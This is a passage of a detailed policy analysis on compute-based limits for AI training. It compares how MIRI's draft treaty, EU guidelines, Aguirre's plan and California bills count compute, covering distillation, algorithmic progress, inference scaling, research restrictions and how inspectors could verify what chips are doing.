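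These forecasts are uncertain, but even if they proved correct, the waiting period would still be useful, because it has its greatest effect after AI has taken over the research. A late cap on research compute would be less useful, because the companies would have had more time to make discoveries that no limit on future research can undo.

Even with perfect timing, a cap on the share of compute used for research needs a reliable measure of total compute. SB 27 lets each developer choose how to measure its operations, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could pick the method that makes its research look smallest.

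## Can compute be counted precisely enough for a legal limit?

An engineer with good records can count the operations in a single training run fairly well. Counting gets harder when a model learned from another model's output, was developed through dozens of trial runs, or contains parts that other companies trained. A law that caps training at 10^24 FLOP therefore needs rules on which computation counts toward the total. Drafters have chosen very different rules, so a model that is legal under one set can be well over the limit under another.

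### Two estimates for one model

The European Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate training compute from hardware (chip-hours × peak speed × utilisation) or from the model's architecture (6 × parameters × training tokens). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: about two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The architecture formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

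DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, can be used to compare the two methods because its developer published the inputs for both. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token.

| Method | Assumption | Estimate (FLOP) |
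|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Architecture | All 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 40% of 16-bit peak speed | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 40% of 8-bit peak speed | 7.6 × 10^24 |

The largest figure is wrong because it counts all the parameters, though most are not used to process any given token. A law that referred to "parameters" without specifying "active parameters" would encourage this mistake.

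Choosing between the two hardware estimates is harder. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chips' peak speed, so an official who assumed 40% utilisation would get 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the first architecture estimate is right, the chips achieved only about 17% of their 8-bit peak. Under a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the assumed utilisation would determine whether the model was legal. Drafters can avoid this problem by requiring developers to use their measured utilisation instead of a typical figure.

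The two methods also count different work. Chip-hours include restarts after crashes and operations that the software repeats to save memory. Repeating these operations can raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work, which is sensible because it teaches the model nothing new. An inspector with only hardware records would have to estimate how much to subtract.

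### Number formats

AI chips can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts once, whatever its precision.

Scher and colleagues chose a stricter rule for MIRI's draft treaty. Developers would count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. The draft gives no conversion for training runs, but it rates chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits. If the same conversion applied to training, 6 × 10^23 operations would count as follows:

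| Format | Commission | 16-bit equivalents only | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 6 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 16-bit | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The words "whichever is higher" matter most for 8-bit training. Without them, a developer could perform 1.8 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic and report 9 × 10^23, just below MIRI's cap. 32-bit operations count double under the rule, but hardly anyone now trains a large language model entirely in 32-bit arithmetic.

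Neither rule measures how much an operation in each format contributes to learning. Researchers could estimate this by training otherwise identical models in different formats, and lawmakers could use the results to weight operations in each format. These weights would track capability better, but officials would need new ones for every new format, and developers would have a reason to dispute them. Counting every operation at least once is cruder but much easier to enforce.

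A law can also leave out a number format by accident. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that the AI Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations, while President Biden's 2023 order referred to "integer or floating-point operations". A cap should use the order's wording, because a developer who found a way to train with integers could otherwise argue that the run involved no floating-point operations.

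### A teacher and a student

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Suppose the law caps each model at 10^24 FLOP, and a developer uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a teacher, 3 × 10^23 to generate data with it and 2 × 10^23 to train a student from scratch on that data. The developer keeps the data private.

| Counting rule | Teacher's training | Generating data | Student's training | Student's total | Legal? |
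|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Excluded | Excluded | Counted | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Commission's guidelines | Excluded | Counted | Counted | 5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Aguirre's plan | Counted | Counted | Counted | 1.3 × 10^24 | No |

MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running a finished teacher model to produce a student model's training data doesn't optimise any parameters, and the draft's articles on definitions and training don't add that compute to the student's total. The approval system partly closes this gap, because both models' training runs are large enough to need permission. Inspectors could find out that the data came from a teacher and refuse permission. The student would also be illegal if it started from a model older than the treaty, because the 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training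 would apply.

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. They must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a teacher model generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exempt the compute used to train the teacher, test the model, and train auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

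These rules apply to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model that generates text, images or video is general-purpose. For models below the systemic-risk category, developers count only the compute that directly changes the parameters. The student model would therefore have a count of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to classify it as general-purpose.

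Aguirre's definition, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, is the broadest. He counts every computation that could have changed the result, and calls these computations the "compute causal graph". A change to the teacher's training could alter the data the teacher generated, and different data could alter the student, so the compute used to train the teacher, generate the data and train the student all counts.

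Whether a cap should count the teacher's compute depends on whether a student can surpass its teacher. If it can't, exempting that compute does little harm, because the teacher was legal and the student is only a version of it that needs less compute. But Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a reused model can match or even exceed the model it started from. A developer could then train a series of models, each the teacher of the next, without any of them going over the cap.

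Under a trigger threshold, the exemption is a problem even if student models are a little weaker than their teachers. A teacher model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would come under the EU's strictest duties. Its student might have most of the same abilities but avoid those duties, unless the Commission designated it individually.

### Trial runs and merged models

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP for each, and keeps the best. Training all 20 takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the chosen version takes only a twentieth of that.

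The answer depends on whether a person or a program chooses among the versions. Aguirre leaves out trials that a developer discards using human judgement. The Commission leaves out experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. If an engineer compared the versions and chose one, the total would be 6 × 10^22 FLOP under Aguirre's rule. If a program searched automatically for the best settings, all 20 versions would count, and the developer would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's definition also covers large-scale automatic searches.

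Exemptions for human judgement made more sense when people ran nearly all experiments. AI agents now do a growing share of the research, and a company could cut its reported total twentyfold by having an employee approve an agent's choice. Drafters could remove this incentive by treating large trial runs the same way whether a person or an AI picks the winner.

Engineers can merge two models by averaging their parameters, which takes hardly any compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the merged model's total includes the compute used to train both original models. MIRI's definition probably doesn't cover averaging, since averaging involves no search or learning.

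Drafters also need to prevent double counting. Suppose a developer merges two models that share a base trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and each model received another 1 × 10^23 FLOP of training before the merge. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but training the merged model took only 7 × 10^23, since the base was trained once. Aguirre's definition avoids this error because it counts a set of computations, which includes each computation only once.

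DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models partly from each other. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, and that V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes R1's training. But DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's base model, so adding the two models' totals would count the base twice.

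### When several companies contribute

A developer that buys another company's data or pays to use its model rarely knows how much compute went into them. Aguirre's causal graph would require this information, and it would also cover the public web, which contains a lot of AI-written text. On a literal reading, a developer who trained on that text would have to count the training compute of every model that wrote some of it, unless a person had significantly changed the text. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so training on text from two such models would bring even a tiny new model to Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP.

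Aguirre is very unlikely to intend that, and drafters could avoid it in several ways. The Commission exempts the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. A law could also treat all text from before a cut-off date as human work.

But the Commission's exemption creates a gap. If the developer in the example published its synthetic data before training on it, the student's total would fall from 5 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

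Casper and colleagues propose a narrower exemption. A developer could leave out the compute used to make open resources that it obtained for free, but would have to count the compute for work that it bought or did itself. The compute would also count if the developer had recently released the open resource itself, for example in the six months before it began work on the new model. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer, so they couldn't stay under a threshold by dividing the work.

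Under these rules, the student's total depends on who trained the teacher. If the developer did, the total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and breaks the cap, but if the teacher was someone else's open model, the total is 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the student is legal. Casper and colleagues defend the exemption by arguing that anyone can already use an open model without effort. This is convincing for a rule aimed at what a company adds, but less so for a cap meant to prevent dangerous models, since the student would be equally capable in both cases. It is also unclear from the principles whether a developer that pays to query a closed model must count any of the compute used to train it.

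Duties are easier to divide among companies than a compute cap. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a company that becomes a provider under the AI Act by modifying someone else's model has to meet only the duties that relate to its modification. It might document the data it added, for example. A cap on total compute can't work this way, because the modified model contains the results of all the earlier training.

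Another solution, proposed in California's vetoed SB 1047, was a second threshold for modifications. A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have counted as a new covered model. Otherwise, it would have counted as a derivative of the original.

### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for compute thresholds in general, without saying how high a threshold should be or what should happen above it:

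1. Count all the compute and technical costs that a developer incurs on the way to the final system, including data preparation and teacher models.
2. Exclude existing open resources.
3. Exclude work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either one is enough.
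7. Update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly.

The first principle is the most important for a cap. Casper and colleagues welcomed the Commission's draft guidelines partly because the draft counted teacher models. The final version, from July 2025, exempts them, so the EU's rules now contain the gap that most worried Casper and colleagues.

The third principle is meant to keep developers from skimping on safety to stay under a threshold. It would exempt training a model to refuse criminal requests, for example. But the same training often makes a model both safer and more useful, and companies have an incentive to describe ordinary improvements as safety work. Casper and colleagues would make developers justify each exemption in a report. Under a cap, requiring approval in advance would be safer, because by the time an auditor rejected a justification, the illegal model would already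 exist.

The sixth principle deals with substitution between money and compute. Human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. A developer close to a compute threshold could therefore use more human-written data, and one close to a cost threshold could use more machine-generated data. A cost threshold would also help when a company buys access to a closed model, since an auditor can check the invoice even if only the seller knows the number of operations.

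### Adjusting for methods that save compute

Pistillo and Villalobos take a different approach to some of the same problems. They recommend that regulators estimate how much compute a method saves and take the saving into account:

| Method | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Distillation and other reuse of models | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
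| Expansion, or making a trained model larger | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
| Extra inference | Consider it together with training compute |

The 15% rule comes from evidence that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the rule for Biden's order, which didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and the three American states now count all fine-tuning, which is better for a cap. If a developer used 9 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^23 for fine-tuning, the total would exceed 10^24, but the 15% rule would ignore the fine-tuning because it used only about 13% as much compute as pre-training. Small amounts of fine-tuning can also greatly improve particular skills. Google fine-tuned its Minerva models on mathematics with less than a tenth of the original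 compute, and their mathematics scores rose significantly.

Adjusting for savings can change the total enough to put a model over the cap. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, the student in the earlier example, trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, is equivalent to a model trained with 2 × 10^24, twice the cap. If a developer uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP in all to train and expand a model, a saving of 20% makes this equivalent to 5 × 10^23 FLOP of ordinary training, which is half the cap. A saving of 76% makes it equivalent to 1.7 × 10^24, which is well above the cap.

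Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. The figures can help a regulator decide which models to examine, but a court could hardly use such a wide range to decide whether a developer had broken the law. Adding up the operations behind a model measures its abilities less accurately, but a developer can calculate the total in advance.

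### What happens if developers choose the method?

The research compute cap in SB 27 limits the share of a company's compute that goes to research, not the total used for one model. It still depends on how developers count training compute because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The teacher and student in the earlier example are far below that threshold under every definition, so a company might be able to leave work on them out of its research share. For a model near the threshold, coverage could depend on whether its total includes the compute used to train a teacher or the models merged into it. The companion bill, AB 1, would also use 10^25 as its threshold for frontier models, according to Mowshowitz.

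The cap has a measurement problem of its own. Suppose a company spends half its H100 hours on research in 16-bit arithmetic and the other half serving customers in 8-bit. It achieves 40% utilisation in research and 10% in serving customers. It could report three different shares:

| Method | Research share |
|---|---|
| Operations possible at peak speed | 33% |
| Chip-hours | 50% |
| Operations performed | 67% |

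SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, so this company could report a share of either 33% or 67% without falsifying any records. Lifland and colleagues add that a developer can also lower its reported share by choosing which chips to use for research. They consider this unfair because companies with a wider mix of chips can lower their share more.

Legislators could fix most of this by prescribing one unit. The research share here would be 50% if measured in H100-equivalent hours, which an auditor could check against an inventory of chips. This unit measures the work performed less precisely, but a company couldn't reduce its research share just by changing number formats.

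### Before training or after it

A cap has to work before anyone knows exactly how much compute a run will use. MIRI's draft requires an estimate before the run starts. If a government later discovers a run over the limit, it must report and stop it, and the developer may continue only with the technical body's approval.

The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, provided the developer documents its assumptions. This tolerance is reasonable for a trigger threshold, since a small error near the threshold affects only who must test and report. But under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could report 8 × 10^23 and, with a 30% error, have used 1.04 × 10^24. To be sure of compliance, it would have to report no more than about 7.7 × 10^23.

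A better rule for a cap would use the estimate only to decide whether training may start. The developer would then keep a running total, starting with the compute used for any teacher model, synthetic data or earlier model, and stop on reaching the limit. For a single run, this is fairly precise, because the developer knows the architecture and can count the tokens as the model processes them. If the run stopped early, the developer could still use the last checkpoint, though it would need to reserve some of its allowance for fine-tuning.

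## How long does a fixed limit keep its meaning?

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable models each year, because developers keep learning to build better models with the same number of operations. If methods improve threefold a year, then three years after the cap began, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one that took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Most recent estimates of the rate are higher, though some of the improvement might stop once a cap was in force.

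### How fast do training methods improve?

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better data. The usual historical figure is about threefold a year, from a study by Ho and colleagues (2024) of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7-fold a year (1.8- to 6.3-fold). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

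These data cover only pre-training and end before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Newer studies include some of the gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models on a single capability scale and assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. It rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, and k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This estimate depends heavily on k, and with other plausible values the yearly gain could be anywhere from zero to 50-fold.

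In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher (2025) objected that the value of k came from only 12 Llama models. He used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several test scores, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, a good reason to distrust any one of them. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

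He checked the trend against two Chinese models released 7.5 months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But it used many more tokens in its answers and cost more to run, so part of the gain came from extra computation during inference.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews these estimates and settles on tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence shoddy. Companies publish little about the compute they use in post-training, and some of the statistical models assume that every company has equally good methods at any time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Amodei's guess in 2025 was about fourfold a year.

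### Would progress continue under a cap?

Scher measured how quickly developers can repeat an existing result with less compute. Reaching a new level of capability may be harder, because developers have no stronger model to learn from and don't yet know that the level can be reached. A worldwide cap would gradually make repeating existing results harder too, because developers could no longer train new, larger models to teach smaller ones. But MIRI's draft treaty leaves existing large models in use, so developers could keep distilling them into smaller ones.

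Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found another reason to expect slower progress. They retrained old and new designs with small amounts of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When they extrapolated to the largest training runs, the changes they studied gave a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. Changes that help more at larger scale multiplied efficiency by 2,700, and the other changes multiplied it by 2.6 over the whole period, about 9% a year.

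Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs, which a cap would prevent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. It also notes that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because companies kept making runs larger. Under a cap, researchers would have strong reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

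The experiments give only weak support for a slow rate. They left out post-training and stopped at 10^18 FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues applied the results to runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

This table shows what a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow at each rate, measured by the compute a developer would have needed for the same result when the cap began. The last column gives the time until a model at the cap could match Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

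| Improvement per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^27 | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 | 2.1 years |

If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, then after three years developers could train models under MIRI's cap as capable as those initially possible under Aguirre's, which is a thousand times higher. The largest estimates of this rate are probably too high, because distillation brings a small model closer to its teacher but doesn't by itself take it beyond the best existing model. Drafters who don't restrict research should still plan for improvement of between threefold and tenfold a year, since developers could use better data and post-training under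 a cap.

The same progress reduces the number of chips a violator needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need about 1,000 two years later. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

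### More inference instead of more training

Developers can also use extra inference in place of training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives two arguments that this could undermine limits on training.

The simpler argument is that a finished model performs better when it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts a tenfold increase in inference compute as equal to about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Few people could afford to run a model this way for every question, but someone with a harmful aim may need only a few answers.

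Ord also argues that a model's best answers can become training data. A developer gives a model extra inference, trains a new model to produce the improved answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. It searched for better moves than its neural network would have chosen, and training then made the network more likely to choose those moves without a search. Within three days, AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional even with the search turned off.

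Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can check its own results. Mathematics and programming are similar, but many other tasks aren't. Ord accepts that the process might soon stop working for language models. If it does work, a training cap would restrict it only partly, since MIRI's draft doesn't count the compute used to generate training data.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested both arguments during a fellowship at MIRI. He combined test results and token counts from the firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For four tests, he grouped the results by number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

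Extra tokens helped less and less, and in every half-year period scores stopped rising beyond some point. Models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference can replace some training but that a developer needs both for the best results.

He estimates that matching a model's performance with ten times less training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as much. His own figures imply a smaller increase. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, which is 14.4 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both numbers fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that earlier researchers had estimated, but the corrected one means that less extra inference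 is needed to make up for the same cut in training compute.

The compute needed to run the model may increase by less than the number of tokens does, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters and so needs fewer operations per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as they do in the standard method Ord describes, the smaller model needs about 3.2 times fewer. Using 14.4 times as many tokens would then take about 4.5 times as much compute.

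The plateau is therefore better evidence against Ord's example than the amount of extra inference needed to replace training compute. If each tenfold saving in training compute requires 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference, 10,000 times the inference would raise a 10^24 model's performance past that of a 10^27 model, but only if scores kept rising all the way, which so far they haven't. However, newer models can generally use more tokens before they stop improving. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a developer runs the model many times and keeps the best answer.

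The benefit also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, the larger trained with nine times the compute of the smaller. The larger model gained five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. If dangerous tasks resemble difficult research, a training cap would remain more effective than the average result suggests, though two models are too few to rely on for this conclusion.

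He found only indirect evidence on Ord's second argument. The cost of reaching a given level of performance on a standard set of tests fell about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold excluding one unusual set of results. Developers are also making models smaller relative to their training compute. Both changes make it cheaper to generate large amounts of training data, but they don't show that any company has made the full cycle work.

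*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This holds for large-scale work but not for single questions. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 times as much inference, one answer takes 2 × 10^18 operations. MIRI's draft leaves up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, sixteen H100s could produce that answer in about five minutes if the attempts ran in parallel, but a million such answers would take them ten years.

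Lawmakers could count inference compute toward the limit, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of a model's performance. Ord sees a serious difficulty with such a limit, because training compute is fixed for a given model but inference compute depends on how each user runs it. The same model could therefore be legal for one customer and illegal for another. He suggests a lower training limit for models trained to use long reasoning. This rule would be easier to apply before release, but it would need to define that training.

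### What can a post-training limit catch?

Developers train a model to reason during post-training, usually with reinforcement learning. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models performed about as well as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. One study that Epoch AI cites found that individual post-training methods typically improved performance as much as five to thirty times the training compute would have. A developer may get these gains with much less compute than pre-training took.

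MIRI's draft limits post-training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. This would stop companies from doing reinforcement learning on the scale of a large pre-training run, but would still allow a lot of training. A model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, could make about 34 million attempts at mathematical or programming problems within the limit. This assumes 10,000 tokens per attempt and eight operations per parameter for each token (two to generate it and six to train on it).

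The draft applies this limit to each post-training run, and its articles on definitions and training contain no rule that successive runs count together. A developer could therefore try to divide a large programme into several runs. Inspectors could refuse any run above 10^22 FLOP, but a developer wouldn't have to report a series of smaller ones. The treaty should instead limit the total post-training of a model and everything derived from it.

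Even a cumulative limit wouldn't cover improvements that don't change the parameters, such as better instructions, search tools or a program that breaks a long task into steps. A limit low enough to stop all valuable post-training would also prevent harmless adaptation and safety fixes.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor basis for regulation because its relationship to risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Many large models scored lower than the best small ones.

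These comparisons use parameter counts, not compute, and training a small model on a huge amount of text can take as many operations as training a large one. But Hooker also lists ways to improve a model with little or no extra training, such as letting it look up documents. The evidence on algorithmic progress since 2024 supports her general point.

Her criticism of how governments choose the numbers is stronger. Researchers can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute, and the laws she examined contain no explanation for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. One model used six times that amount without presenting a clearly greater risk, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. A count of operations also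 doesn't show whether a model has had safety training.

Defenders of trigger thresholds can accept most of this. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, and *Beyond Training* describes thresholds as useful for screening but not enough on their own.

That defence doesn't work for a cap, which bans models without examining them. MIRI instead defends its cap as a precaution that can apply before a dangerous model exists. It cites Hooker and agrees that compute tracks capability only roughly, but expects compute to be a better guide once a treaty has slowed the improvement of methods and data. This is a coherent answer for someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger, but it makes the cap depend on the research ban.

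Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentage of the models released each year, along with an index of several risk measures. Such a threshold would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but it would be a bad way to set a cap because the limit would rise whenever developers trained larger models.

### Changing the number

Lawmakers could lower the cap on a schedule. If methods improved threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years to keep forbidding the same capabilities. At tenfold a year, the cap would reach 10^22, MIRI's threshold for approval, after two years. A schedule would then need much stricter limits on small clusters, which are the hardest to find.

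A schedule written into a treaty could also be badly wrong. Suppose the cap falls threefold a year but methods improve tenfold a year. After three years, developers could stay under the cap and still train a model that would have taken 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, 37 times the original limit. If the cap instead fell tenfold a year while methods improved threefold, it would end up 37 times too strict and would ban models that nobody had considered dangerous.

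Officials could instead adjust the cap to measured progress. Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would keep the treaty's technical body somewhat informed about improvements. But those runs may use only permitted methods, so a developer with a secret new method would have good reason to hide it from inspectors. Officials could run small experiments themselves, though Gundlach's results suggest these would underestimate how much a method helps in a larger run.

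Emergency changes are better suited to sudden discoveries. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the historical rate. After a similar discovery, the Director-General in MIRI's proposal could lower the cap to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at once, and could also reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and widen the research ban. But someone has to tell the Director-General about the discovery, and either the United States or China could block the changes after thirty days.

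Lowering the cap doesn't affect models that developers have already trained. Capability tests could identify dangerous ones, including small models that a compute limit misses, and regulators could test checkpoints before a run finishes. But if a model turns out to be dangerous, Barnett warns that governments might be unable to prove to one another that they had deleted every copy. The parameters of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Tests are a valuable addition to a cap, but a government that fears a single dangerous model can't rely on them alone.

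### Restricting research

To keep a fixed limit meaningful for longer, MIRI's draft would restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover methods for training across scattered clusters, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The technical body would classify restricted research as either prohibited or permitted under monitoring, and countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind.

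Each country would set up an agency to advise researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. The draft cites precedents from nuclear policy. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created. An international centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

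Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative approach unnoticed.

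Research is harder to police than chips because an idea has no fixed location and may need very little equipment to test. The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation performs in 42 minutes. No limit on clusters could cover work of that size. Researchers might also move to countries that refuse interviews, and governments might not let foreign inspectors see classified programmes.

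A training cap would itself make such research less productive. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has warned that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Epoch AI. Researchers who could not run large tests would have trouble telling which ideas worked. They could still look for methods useful below the cap, which they could test fully.

The ban would also prevent work that makes AI cheaper and more energy-efficient, and officials would have to judge whether a medical or scientific project advanced general abilities. Barnett nevertheless thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He warns that these limits would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research, because interviews and employment records help find only human researchers. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips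 in a data centre were working on, even when nobody was training a model.

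## Could inspectors verify what declared chips are doing?

Suppose inspectors know where a company's AI chips are and what the company has declared it uses them for. (Hidden data centres are a separate problem.) With today's methods, the inspectors could count the chips and calculate the most work the chips could do in a month. They couldn't prove that a company with a government's help was using the chips only as declared. In 2026, several teams showed how to tell training from inference, but their largest real test used eight chips at once.

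### One run, step by step

Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. For a 30-day month, the company declares that 1,000 chips will train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and that the other 9,000 will serve customers. At 40% utilisation, the training takes 26 days. A full set of checks would go like this:

1. Inspectors register every chip by its serial number and install cameras, so that nobody can add or remove chips unnoticed.
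2. The company declares which programs will run on which chips and hands over hashes of its code and data. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but nobody can work out the contents from it.
3. Meters on the power cables and taps on the network cables record how much electricity the chips use and what data they exchange.
4. At random moments, each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory, and the inspectors receive a hash of it.
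5. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the training at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats each stretch from one checkpoint and compares the result with the next.
6. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that the declared work needed and compare them with the 7.2 million available that month.

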